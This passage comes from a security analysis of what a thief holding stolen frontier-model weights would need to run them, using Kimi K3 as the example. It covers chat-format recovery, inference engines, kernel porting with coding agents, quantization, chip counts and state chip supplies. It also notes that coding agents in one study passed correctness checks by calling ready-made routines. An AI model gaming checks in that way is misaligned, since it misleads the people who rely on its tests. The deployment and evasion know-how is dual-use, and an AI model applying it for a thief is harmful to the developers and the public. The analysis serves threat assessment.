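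The last resort is to fit the model with a different tokenizer. *Zero-Shot Tokenizer Transfer* (2024) describes how researchers were already doing this by giving the new tokens provisional embedding rows and then training further, sometimes updating only part of the model. A common way to choose these rows is to average the old rows for the same text, which requires the old tokenizer. A thief without it would need more training, and so more chips and more skill.

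### The layout of a conversation

With the right tokenizer, a model can continue a passage, but the thief also needs the chat format to get it to answer questions and use tools reliably. Every stage of post-training relies on this format, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), so the model learns to behave as an assistant when particular control tokens appear in a particular order. The prompt ends by opening the assistant's turn, which signals the model to reply.

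There is no standard set of markers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the formats of five small open-weight models:

| Model | How the format marks a user's message |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Start marker, role name, line break, text, end marker |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Role name between two header markers, blank line, text, end marker |
| Phi-3-Mini-Instruct | One marker that itself names the role, line break, text, end marker |
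| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Text between an opening and a closing instruction tag |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | The ordinary words "User" and "Assistant", each with a colon |

Most of these markers are single vocabulary entries with their own rows, and a thief would probably look for them at the end of the table. In o200k_base, *tiktoken 3.5.1* shows 199,998 regular tokens, followed by an end-of-text marker at number 199,999 and another control token at 200,018. It is harder to work out what each marker does. *Broken Tokens?* notes that when developers train a model on example conversations, they conventionally score it only on the reply. This trains the model to write the markers that end a reply, set off its reasoning or open a tool call, so a thief can watch for those in its output. The model gets much less training in writing the markers around users' messages and tool results, so the thief would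 have to guess those and see which guesses improved the answers.

Token counts also reveal a little about the chat format. *ctok* reports that the format adds seven tokens around a single message for models up to Opus 4.6 and six for Opus 4.8, and its counts imply eleven for Opus 4.7. Up to Opus 4.7, the words "Human" and "Assistant" became special turn markers when they appeared between a blank line and a colon. In Opus 4.8 they are ordinary text, even though the vocabulary is the same, so a thief with the right tokenizer can still have an outdated chat format.

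*Broken Tokens?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on instructions and replies joined without any markers. Given an instruction alone, the model failed to write coherent text, and its spelling score fell from 0.786 to 0.0698. When they used a plain layout with the words "Question" and "Answer" in both training and testing, the model did about as well as with the original format. The choice of markers seems arbitrary, provided that the model is used with the same ones it was trained on. A thief would therefore have to find the developer's format unless they could retrain the model on a simpler one.

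### How Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls

A format that is nearly right can do a lot of damage, as an engineer found when running Kimi K2, a predecessor of K3, on vLLM. The engineer used a public test that Moonshot AI had made for comparing companies that host the model. It contains 4,000 requests, some of which call for a tool. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the results:

| Set-up | Tool calls attempted | Correctly formatted |
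|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,286 | 1,286 |
| vLLM, first run | 248 | 218 |
| vLLM, after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 |

The engineer had the complete public download, including the tokenizer and chat template, but still got fewer than a fifth of the expected calls because of three faults.

The first and most harmful was a missing reply marker. K2's template adds the opening of the assistant's turn only if the calling program turns on a particular setting. The template's code accepted that setting through a catch-all for extra options and didn't list it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passed on only the settings a template listed, so it dropped this one without warning. The prompt ended with the user's message, and K2 continued in plain text instead of starting a structured reply. The engineer found the cause by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text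 straight to the model, which made most of the failures disappear.

The second fault appeared in conversations with earlier tool calls. An assistant message that consists only of a tool call has no text, and the test recorded this as an empty string. vLLM converted the empty string into a list containing one empty piece of text. K2's template expected a string, so it printed the list, including its brackets, in a part of the prompt that should have been empty.

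The third fault was in the labels of the tool calls. K2's format labels each call with "functions", a dot, the tool's name, a colon and a number. Conversations begun on other systems contained labels such as "search:0", and K2 sometimes copied that style and wrote "search:2". vLLM's software needed the dot to find the tool's name, so it threw away these otherwise valid calls. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming all the old labels before the conversation reaches the model.

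Moonshot's engineers helped throughout. They changed the template to list the missing setting and to handle both strings and lists, and they explained the hidden renaming step. A thief without their help could still find the first two faults as the engineer did, by comparing prompts and reading the raw text. The renaming step is harder to guess because it happens inside Moonshot's service and nothing in the download reveals it. As with Llama 2's wrong ε, the developer's published score showed that something was wrong.

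After the repairs, vLLM counted 1,007 correctly formatted calls out of 1,325, or 76%. (The accompanying text gives 971 correct calls and 316 errors, which may come from a different run.) K2 now made about as many calls as on Moonshot's service, though not always in the same places. Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that were unavailable in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these errors with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would lead to an unavailable tool. The public download didn't include the Enforcer and vLLM had no equivalent, so these errors continued even with the developer's help.

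Kimi K2's template writes the whole conversation, including control tokens, as one string, which the tokenizer then converts into token numbers. K3's prompt program instead produces the token numbers directly, which lets it keep control tokens separate from text written by a user or a tool. vLLM has Python and Rust versions of this program, with a matching parser for the model's output. By K3's release, vLLM could also restrict what the model writes inside a tool call, much as the Enforcer does.

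A thief who has K3's folder can run the program as it is. K2's published template would be a good starting point for a thief without the folder, because its message headings have the same layout as K3's. A company that has never released a model's weights may not have published a template for a related model, and the thief would then have to work out the format from the model's output.

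## The software that runs the model correctly and fast

A thief who knows the architecture, tokenizer and chat format still needs software to run the model. A short PyTorch program can do this for a small model. A frontier model is too big for one chip, and a program that handled one request at a time would leave most of the hardware idle, so operators use an inference engine. Two of the most popular, vLLM and SGLang, are free to download.

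The engine divides the weights among the chips. It can cut each large table into strips, so every chip does part of every multiplication. The chips must then exchange and add their partial results, usually twice per layer, or 186 times per token for K3's 93 layers. The engine can also put whole experts on different chips, or give each chip a run of consecutive layers.

Scheduling is hard because reading a prompt and writing a reply load the chips differently. A chip can process a prompt's tokens together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It produces a reply one token at a time and spends most of that time fetching data from memory. An engine therefore writes many replies in parallel and fits new prompts in between. *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how the hosting company Umans served the model. On one eight-chip machine, the worst pause in the middle of a reply fell from about 22 seconds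 to 1.26 seconds after Umans let the engine mix pieces of new prompts with replies in progress.

The engine also controls which conversations keep their KV cache on the accelerators and calls the kernels that do the arithmetic. An engine can do all this correctly without being fast, and vice versa.

### Same weights, different answers

After Moonshot AI released K2 Thinking, an earlier open-weight model, users reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a post on Moonshot's site, attributes many of these to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature and top-p on its own service and checking that customers passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it. It then noticed a large gap in scores on one benchmark between its own service and another company's. It tested a range of hosts and found such gaps were widespread.

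Moonshot turned its checks into the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which has six tests:

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the service enforces the right limits on temperature, top-p and other settings |
| OCRBench | Image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of many kinds of image |
| AIME 2025 | Long answers, where cache bugs and damage from quantization show up |
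| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format |
| SWE-Bench | Whole coding tasks |

Long answers are a good test because the model rereads its cache for every new token, so an error in the cache can affect everything after it. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each. Moonshot publishes its own scores for comparison and works with the makers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the causes of errors. The post ends with a call for the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly to be open too. The developer of a stolen model would try to keep that knowledge secret.

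The post doesn't include the hosts' scores, but another model's scores varied widely between hosts. In August 2025 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on eleven hosts, using the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the results. Six hosts scored 93.3% (28 of the 30 questions), Amazon 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, and CompactifAI 36.7%. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its low score. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this, and five days after Willison's post Azure scored 93.3%, while Amazon had dropped to 80.0%.

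Microsoft has plenty of engineers and a close relationship with OpenAI, yet it served a weakened model until somebody compared it with other hosts. A thief couldn't make that comparison with an unreleased model. Someone who tested the model could also misread the result. The vLLM project warns that a low score for K3 is more often due to answers being cut short than to wrong answers, because the model reasons at length before it answers.

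Such faults matter more on long tasks. A thief who wants a single answer loses little if the model gets 24 questions right instead of 28. But if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it finishes 13% of the time.

### What engine authors had to rebuild for Kimi K3

K3's predecessor, K2.5, closely resembled models that the SGLang engine already ran, so most of the existing code worked. K3 broke many of the engine's assumptions, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, an account by SGLang's developers.

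The biggest change is in attention. The 69 layers that keep a fixed-size summary in place of a KV cache use Kimi Delta Attention, which stores the summary as one table and updates it with each token. SemiAnalysis (2026), in *Kimi K3*, derives the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

S_new = S′ − β (S′k − v) kᵀ

Here k and v are the token's key and value, S′ is the old table after its entries have faded by learned amounts, and β sets how strongly the new token changes the table. S′k is what the faded table returns for the key, so the part in brackets is its error. Suppose the faded table is a single row, (3, 2), the key is (1, 0), the value is 5 and β is 0.5. The table returns 3, which is 2 too low. The update changes the row to (4, 2), which halves the error.

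This saves a lot of memory in long conversations, but it makes it harder to reuse work when several requests begin with the same text, such as a system prompt. With ordinary attention, an engine can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where two requests diverge. The recurrent table holds only its latest state, and the engine can't recover earlier ones from it, so it has to save copies along the way. LMSYS puts one copy for all 69 layers at about 54 megabytes on each of eight chips, so saving a copy after every token of a 100,000-token conversation would take 5.4 terabytes per chip. By comparison, the ordinary cache for K3's other 24 layers takes about 27 kilobytes per token.

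Engine developers had to work out which copies are worth keeping. vLLM saves one at the end of each prompt, where the next turn of a conversation usually resumes, and can save others at intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. It can also wait until the same opening text has appeared twice before saving a copy there.

K3 also applies attention across its layers. In most models, each layer adds its result to a running total, and later layers receive only that total. K3 keeps the results of earlier blocks of layers, and each layer takes its own weighted mixture of up to nine of them. This requires little arithmetic, but an engine designed around a single running total has no place to store the separate results. LMSYS had to add special paths to SGLang's layer code. vLLM added a kernel that calculates the whole mixture at once, which avoids moving the same data in and out of memory many times.

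K3 compresses each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the experts, then expands their combined result. SemiAnalysis thinks this may be how Moonshot increased the number of active experts from 8 to 16 without sending more data between chips. The experts also use a new activation function, SiTU. No existing expert kernel in SGLang worked with this design without changes. One of vLLM's fast kernels didn't support SiTU, so the engine would have used a slower one.

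A slow fallback may be good enough for a thief. The first working version of K3 in SGLang wrote 44.3 tokens per second for a single user, already faster than most people read. LMSYS then made fifteen rounds of improvements and reached 112.5, about two and a half times as fast. The largest group of gains, 27.6 tokens per second, came from speeding up the exchanges between chips. But an amateur using plain PyTorch would not reach even 44.3, because SGLang already had good kernels and Moonshot was helping.

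vLLM reports 118 tokens per second for a single user on sixteen of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and 370 with a helper. The helper is a small draft model that guesses the next seven tokens. K3 checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps those it accepts, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. On code K3 moves ahead by about 4.7 tokens per pass, and on creative writing by about 2.6. The company Inferact trained the draft model specially for K3, so a thief with a different model would have to train another.

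Many thieves could do without a draft model. When Umans tried a different one in SGLang with eight agent sessions at once, total output fell from 173.8 to 127.0 tokens per second. At that load, the chips spent time checking guesses that K3 rejected when they could have been working on other sessions.

Drafting also led to a bug that a thief could easily miss. When K3 rejects a guess, the engine has to undo that guess's effect on the recurrent table. LMSYS does this by storing the inputs for each guess and replaying only the accepted ones. An early version recalculated one value with a slightly different formula, so the table "quietly drifted underneath" while every output looked correct. The corrected version matches the slower method bit for bit. A thief can check each faster version of the model against a slow, simple one in the same way.

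### Help from Moonshot, and a host without any

Besides the published weights, the engine developers had help from Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD. In a preview a few days before the release, vLLM's developers thanked Moonshot for sharing details of the architecture early and for contributing the first version of the model code and the work on reusing shared openings. Moonshot also published FlashKDA, its kernels for the recurrent layers. Nvidia supplied kernels for the recurrent layers and the mixing across depth, and AMD worked on support for its chips. At the suggestion of vLLM's developers, Moonshot had announced K3 before releasing the weights, which gave engine developers time to test their code on a finished model. SemiAnalysis found K3 easier to get running than another large Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, and credited better documentation and preparation.

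Umans wasn't in Moonshot's partner programme, and nobody briefed it before the release. It downloaded the weights on 27 July like everyone else and had K3 online the same day. The company concluded that it needed open weights, but not a partner deal, to serve a model on its first day.

That is true of Umans, but it had more than the weights. It credits SGLang and vLLM, which both released K3 support that day, and describes its own patches as "small and boring on purpose". The patches corrected how the engine counted and allocated memory and added a safeguard to one kernel. Even so, Umans's first set-up could safely handle only two agent sessions at a time, and locked up when the company tried four. Within days, a different set-up on newer chips was generating 1,163 tokens per second across 64 requests.

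So a small company can run one of the largest models in the world if somebody else has already adapted an engine to it. The Umans example doesn't show that a small company could have adapted the engine itself. A thief with an unusual closed model would be closer to vLLM's position before the release, but without help from Moonshot or Nvidia.

### Private engines and unfamiliar chips

Closed models run on engines that outsiders haven't seen, but a thief wouldn't have to rebuild one from scratch. Scheduling, batching and most memory management work much the same way for any language model. vLLM's new cache code for K3, for example, now also works for other models that mix recurrent and ordinary attention.

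Many of the kernels can be reused too. In *FastKernels*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of components from 47 model designs and tried to assemble every architecture in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, without adding any new operations. They succeeded with 472 of 499, and only five needed a new kind of operation. They checked each one on just a few runs, sometimes with random weights, so the result shows that the calculations matched, but not that the models would keep their benchmark scores. These designs were all published, but a closed model would have to be quite unusual to make most of the public software useless.

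The chips are a bigger obstacle. Google runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as Nvidia chips. A kernel for a TPU won't run on an Nvidia chip, so a thief who stole Google's serving code would probably use it as a description of the calculation and write new kernels. The format of the weights can also tie them to particular hardware. Oliaro and colleagues couldn't test one model on Nvidia's H200 because its weights were in a 4-bit format whose kernels need the newer Blackwell chips. A thief could convert such weights to a more widely supported format, but they might then take up several times as much memory.

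A model can run slowly on less familiar hardware until the software improves. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* reports that a newer version of vLLM raised K2.5's throughput on the same AMD chips 7.7-fold in 25 days. Each chip's peak throughput was still only about two-thirds that of an Nvidia B200. Older Nvidia chips can also lack well-tuned software. K3 needs specially tuned kernels to run fast on the Hopper generation, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* found that these didn't exist because nobody was working on them. A thief with leftover or smuggled chips may have to write such kernels alone.

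### Coding agents in place of engineers

In 2024, a thief who had to write this software would have needed to hire specialists. Coding agents now do much of this work, and they do it best when a program can check the result.

Hobbyists, for example, rebuild the source code of video games from the finished programs, to move old games to new machines or to find glitches. In the strictest form, matching decompilation, the rebuilt code has to compile into exactly the same program as the original, so a computer can check each attempt. A moderately sized game used to take groups of volunteers years. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that decomp.dev, a site that tracked such projects, announced on 15 October 2026 that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had fallen apart. Its administrator said that models such as GPT-6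 Astra could speed up the work greatly "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews", but also complained that people were rushing out barely functional versions.

A thief who has the developer's compiled serving program is in much the same position as these hobbyists. An agent can translate the program piece by piece, run both versions on the same input and correct any difference. The Gemma 3n project got partway using much weaker models in 2025. A thief with only the weight file has no original program to compare against, so the agent has to rely on perplexity and benchmark scores to check its work.

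Kernels are easier to check, because any slow but correct version of an operation can serve as the answer key. Making them fast is harder. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, tested six coding agents on 30 operations taken from the Chinese company Alibaba's own servers. They compared each kernel with the shortest time the chip could possibly take:

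T = max(F / P, M / B)

F is the number of calculations, and P is the fastest rate at which the chip can do them. M is the amount of data to move, and B is the rate at which memory can supply it. A kernel that takes ten times as long as T scores 0.1. The best agent scored 0.107 overall, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used. Some agents passed the correctness check by calling ready-made PyTorch routines instead of writing much of a kernel themselves.

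The result is less discouraging for a thief than it looks. Even good kernels fall short of T, so a score of 0.107 doesn't mean a tenth of normal speed. The test also kept the agents off the web, which a thief would have no reason to do. When Yang and colleagues gave an agent 244 documents of expert advice and 298 files of example kernels, and had it repeatedly measure and revise its work, it beat Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both of the attention operations they tried. The agents in the test had mostly lacked knowledge of the hardware, and much of that knowledge is public. A ready-made PyTorch routine would be enough for a thief who only needs correct output.

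Oliaro and colleagues gave five agents much more time, typically 6 to 12 hours per operation for three of them. Tested one operation at a time, Claude Code wrote correct kernels for 131 of 132, and on average they were faster than those in the leading engines. But when the researchers put an agent's best kernels into a complete model, only 22 of the 110 combinations they tried ran correctly without changes. Most of the faults they could trace were crashes or conflicts with other software, which are easy to notice, but some kernels passed every test in isolation and then corrupted the model's output.

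After the researchers replaced the faulty kernels with the standard ones, language models ran within 6% of their usual speed. If a stolen model used a new kind of layer, the thief would have no standard kernel to restore, only a slow one. Claude Code's kernels worked in 6 of the 11 test models, but a system that added planning and review to the same Claude model got all 11 working.

Commercial work on AMD chips supports the same conclusion. Varadarajan and the company Wafer, which supplied the agent, report raising K2.5 from 22.5 to 255.2 tokens per second on eight AMD chips with no loss of accuracy. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and engineers took part throughout.

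A few capable engineers with good agents could probably now do porting work that would have needed a specialist team in 2024, if they have a correct version to test against. Getting that first correct version is still the hard part for a thief who has only the weights file of a model with an unpublished architecture. Agents also need hardware to test on. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers complain that a shortage of stable test clusters keeps them from benefiting fully from coding agents. A thief with barely enough chips to hold the model would have to stop using it whenever an agent tested a new kernel on all of it.

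## How many chips it takes

The chips that run a model have to hold all its weights in memory, with room left for the conversations in progress. The total is

M = P × b + N × (F + L × c)

where P is the number of parameters and b is the number of bytes each one takes up. N is the number of conversations, L is the length of each in tokens, and c is the size of the cache per token. F is a fixed amount per conversation. Most models need almost none, but K3 needs room for its summary tables.

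### The minimum for Kimi K3

For K3, P × b is 2.8 trillion × 0.56 bytes, or about 1.56 terabytes. Umans calculates that this fits on eight B300 chips but not on eight B200s. A server with eight B300s has 2,304 GB of memory (288 GB per chip), which leaves 743 GB to spare. One with eight B200s has 1,536 GB, about 25 GB too little. AMD (2026) also ran K3 on a single server, with eight of its MI355X chips.

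Each chip has 93 GB of spare memory, which the conversations share. In the usual arrangement, every chip stores a full copy of the KV cache. LMSYS gives figures of 54 MB per conversation plus 27 KB per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 2.75 GB on each chip. By that calculation, the server would have room for 33 such conversations. LMSYS had room for only 1.5 million tokens, or 15 such conversations, presumably because the engine also needs memory for its calculations and for saved copies of the summary tables. LMSYS then had each chip store only every eighth token of a conversation, which raised the capacity to 12.2 million tokens.

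Moonshot AI gave only 24 of K3's 93 layers a growing cache, so one conversation of a million tokens takes 27 GB on each chip. If all 93 layers had one, it would take about 105 GB, which is more than the server has free.

Moonshot AI advises using at least 64 accelerators for efficiency, but a thief can start with eight. The cloud company Hyperstack explains that K3 runs more efficiently when more chips share very fast connections. Memory is part of the reason. If each of 64 B300 chips holds one sixty-fourth of the experts (23 GB) and its own copy of everything else (111 GB), it has 154 GB free for conversations, compared with 93 GB per chip in the eight-chip server. This makes 64 chips the right number for a business with many customers.

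The minimum is the same for K3.1 Pro. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives the same 1.56 terabytes for the model's files and reports running it on one server with eight B300 chips. Long conversations should take less computation, though. According to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026), Moonshot replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones.

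No leading American company publishes the size of its best model, so K3 is only a guide to how many chips a stolen model would need. The number of bits per parameter matters as much as the number of parameters. A model with 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take up 10 terabytes and need at least 35 B300 chips. Stored as compactly as K3, the same model would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on 10 chips, though it would need a few more to handle conversations. A developer that serves a compact version to its customers may have both versions on its machines, and the compact one would be more useful to a thief with few chips.

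### Speed for one user and for many

To write a token, the chips have to fetch from memory every weight that the token uses. This sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second ≤ W / A

W is the combined memory bandwidth of the chips, meaning how many bytes they can fetch per second, and A is the number of active bytes per token.

A is about 137 GB for K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token. That is more than twice the 58 GB those parameters would take at 0.56 bytes each, because Moonshot AI stored only the routed experts at 4 bits. The 16 routed experts that a token uses in each layer add up to about 49 billion parameters and 26 GB. The other 55 billion parameters, mostly in the attention layers and shared experts, take 2 bytes each, or 111 GB. Each B300 can fetch about 8 terabytes per second, so W is 64 terabytes per second for eight chips and the limit is about 470 tokens per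 second.

The measured speed is about a quarter of that. vLLM reports 111 tokens per second for a single user on eight chips, without a draft model. At that speed each token takes 9 milliseconds, and reading the weights should take about 2 of them. Most of the remaining time is spent starting hundreds of small kernels and waiting for the chips to exchange results. Doubling the number of chips doubles the bandwidth, but it raised vLLM's speed only from 111 to 118 tokens per second, so a thief with one urgent task would gain little from extra chips.

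Extra chips are much more useful for running many conversations. When an engine writes a token for each of several conversations in the same step, it fetches the attention weights once for all of them. The experts are more complicated, because different tokens need different ones. If every expert is equally popular, the share that the engine has to fetch for N conversations is

1 − (1 − 16/896)^N

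With 64 conversations this is already 68%, and with a few hundred it is nearly everything. The following figures are for eight B300 chips and leave out the cache:

| Conversations | Weights fetched per step | Weights fetched per token written | Upper limit per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 GB | 137 GB | 470 tokens per second |
| 8 | 305 GB | 38 GB | 210 tokens per second |
| 64 | 1,100 GB | 17 GB | 58 tokens per second |
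| 512 | 1,560 GB | 3 GB | 41 tokens per second |

Each conversation gets slower, but the server as a whole produces far more text. The saving is limited because each conversation has its own cache, which the engine must read separately. At 100,000 tokens, the cache adds at least 2.7 GB of reading per token written, and 512 such conversations wouldn't fit in the server's memory anyway.

If a B300 rents for $5 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $40 an hour. A single user at 111 tokens per second would get about 400,000 tokens an hour, at $100 per million. Sharing a server lowers the cost per token. LMSYS ran 48 recorded coding-agent sessions at once on eight GB300 chips, which are B300s in a different kind of server, and the sessions generated 541 tokens per second in total. At the same rent, that is about $21 per million, including the cost of processing the prompts. Moonshot charged $15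 per million output tokens for K3 at launch and charges $10 for K3.1 Pro, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). A lone thief could pay about ten times as much per token as a customer of a similar model.

### How many agents a stock of chips can run

The LMSYS test is the best available guide to how many agents a thief could run, because it used real agent sessions. It ran 48 sessions on eight chips, or six per chip. Total throughput was still rising at that point, so six is probably too low. If memory were the only limit, the eight chips' 12.2 million tokens of cache would hold 122 sessions of 100,000 tokens, or about 15 per chip.

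| Chips | Copies of the model | Agents at the tested rate | Agents if only memory limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 96 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 12,500 | 600,000 | 1.5 million |

These estimates depend on several assumptions:

- The stolen model is the same size as K3 and has the same kind of attention. A model with an ordinary cache in every layer would support far fewer agents.
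- The chips are GB300s in groups of eight with fast connections.
- The thief's software is as good as SGLang was after LMSYS had tuned it.
- Each agent carries about 100,000 tokens of history, and most of what it sends is already in the cache. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T* describes recorded coding sessions in this way.
- At the tested rate, each agent writes about 11 tokens per second, or just under a million a day. In the memory-limited case it could be slower.
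- All the chips work all the time and do nothing else. A real fleet would lose some to breakdowns and maintenance.

The speed assumption matters most for a thief with few chips. Sixteen chips can run 96 slow agents, or two fast ones at about 110 tokens per second each. Someone breaking into a network against active defenders might prefer the two fast agents, while someone searching a large body of code for flaws would want the 96 slow ones.

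LMSYS also measured up to 2,633 tokens per second per chip, about 39 times the rate in the agent test. That figure counts both the text the model reads and the text it writes, and it comes from a set-up with separate servers for reading and writing. A thief with thousands of chips could copy that set-up and do better than the table suggests, but 16 chips leave little room to split the work this way.

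### Making do with less

A thief without eight B300 chips can use older ones. vLLM's instructions for Moonshot AI's K3 include a set-up with two servers of H200 chips, from the generation before the B200, while Nvidia's instructions call for 32 H200s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100 chips, which are older still. Nvidia announced them in 2022, and they aren't on vLLM's list for K3. With 80 GB each, they have 2,560 GB of memory in total.

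Hyperstack rents those 32 chips for $64 an hour, so an afternoon of questions would cost a few hundred dollars and a month of continuous use about $46,000. The source is Hyperstack's guide to its own service, and a slow set-up on old chips would run fewer agents than the table above suggests. Still, somebody who wants a few answers could rent the chips for a small sum instead of buying them for several hundred thousand dollars.

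Renting also risks exposing the thief. Cloud companies usually want to know who is paying, and the thief has to put 1.56 terabytes of stolen weights on someone else's machines, where an inspector might recognise them from the tensor names and shapes. A thief could use a false identity or a hacked account, but a hacked account with 32 idle H100s is hard to find, and its owner would soon notice the bill.

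Heavier quantization also saves memory. K3 is only 25 GB too large for eight B200 chips. Storing the experts at about 3 bits per weight instead of 4 would shrink the whole model to roughly 1.2 terabytes, leaving over 300 GB free on the eight B200s. At about 2 bits, the model would be around 0.9 terabytes and fit on four B300s.

Compression lowers the model's quality. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit experts, but not 3-bit or 2-bit ones, so a thief who went lower would have to find out how much ability was left. Judging by CompactifAI's low score with gpt-oss-120b, heavy compression can do a lot of damage. Milder compression may do much less, and a thief could rent a larger machine for a day to compare the compressed model with the original.

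The slowest option is to keep most of the model in a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on accelerators. A large server has room for it. One of the set-ups in vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* reserves 2,399 GB of ordinary memory just for cached conversations, which is one and a half times the size of K3's weights.

The bandwidth of ordinary memory limits how fast the model can run. At 500 GB per second, a reasonable figure for a good server, reading all 137 GB for every token would limit the speed to 3.6 tokens per second. If the thief put the 111 GB of weights that every token uses on two H100s and left only the experts in ordinary memory, the limit would rise to about 19. The real speeds would be lower. At 3 tokens per second, a reply with 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly two hours. That could be acceptable for a single dangerous question, but an agent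 that needs hundreds of such turns would take weeks.

### Who has the chips

A criminal group can probably afford to run a model like K3, at least on rented machines and for short periods. Ransomware gangs have collected single payments of millions of dollars, enough to rent 32 H100s for years. Those chips would run dozens of agents, perhaps a few hundred. The group would have more trouble keeping the machines without attracting attention and finding people who could set them up.

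A mid-sized state could plausibly get a thousand chips by buying them or taking over part of a national computing centre. That would be enough to run thousands of agents. A state under American sanctions would find it harder, but the first copy of the model needs only one to four servers, which a front company could rent or smuggle in. Export controls would have to be almost perfect to keep a determined government from running even one copy.

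China has far more chips than either, despite American controls on what it can buy. Lohn testified to a US congressional commission in April (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026) that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled AI chips. At $50,000 per chip, every billion dollars buys 20,000 chips, enough for 2,500 copies of K3 and 120,000 agents at the tested rate. Lohn also described the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that tracks such shipments, as underfunded and predicted more bills that would require chips to report their location.

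The US loosened its export controls on chips late in 2025. But in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China hadn't bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn's explanation is that the Chinese government wants to build up its own chip industry, even if that means shortages for now. If so, China's supply of foreign chips depends partly on its own policy, which it could relax if it suddenly had a much better model to run.

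Chinese companies also rent chips from foreign owners, but US government pressure can disrupt these deals too. On 5 November 2026, TechNode carried a report that the American company Oracle had cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under such pressure. Both governments can see an ordinary commercial deal of that size. A thief would need far fewer chips for a first copy, and would be unwise to run a stolen American model on machines that an American company controls.

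China's domestic supply of AI chips is large and growing. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham thinks these were probably Huawei's older Ascend 910B or something similar, with 64 GB of memory each. If so, 32 of them could hold K3, and Meituan's cluster could hold more than 1,500 copies. Another Chinese chipmaker, Cambricon, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025.

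These chips come from different makers and use different software, so they don't combine well for training. That matters less for running a finished model, since each group of chips can have its own copy, but the thief would still have to port the model to each kind of chip. The chips are also already in use. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's customers use 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that 16,000 Huawei chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion a day with DeepSeek's larger V4 model. A Chinese company that wanted to run a stolen model at scale would have to take chips away from its own models.

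### Running on Chinese chips

A model developed for Nvidia chips may use number formats that a Chinese chip can't calculate with. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that Huawei's Ascend 910C doesn't support. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek has worked around this by converting the weights to INT8, which also uses 8 bits.

INT8 values are evenly spaced, while FP8 values are closer together near zero and further apart away from it. For a group of weights between −1 and 1, INT8 divides the range from 0 to 1 into 127 steps of about 0.0079, so a weight of 0.003 becomes 0. In the usual version of FP8, scaled to the same range, it becomes about 0.0031. A weight of 0.9 is more accurate in INT8, at 0.898, than in FP8, at 0.929. The conversion therefore changes many weights slightly and turns some small ones into 0 unless the programmer gives them their own scale, so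 the thief has to test the converted model.

K3 raises the same problem with 4-bit weights. vLLM's instructions link to a separate version of K3 for Huawei's chips, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit numbers for the rest of the calculation. This version is about the same size as the original, so it would fit on 16 910C chips, which have 128 GB of memory each. Without a 4-bit version, the thief would have to store the weights at 8 bits, which takes 2.8 terabytes and at least 22 chips. A chip can also save memory by storing weights in one format and calculating in another, but somebody has to write a kernel that expands each weight just before using it.

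Cunningham estimates that 16,000 of the 910C chips match about 5,000 to 5,500 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, in raw speed. That comparison uses 16-bit arithmetic, which both support in hardware. Blackwell chips are faster in 8-bit and 4-bit floating point, so the gap could be wider for a compact model. Liang's own figure was 4,000.

Raw speed isn't what limits a model that is writing text, however, and Huawei's chips do comparatively well at fetching data from memory. Cunningham's estimates of how many Huawei chips match one Nvidia GB300 depend on the job:

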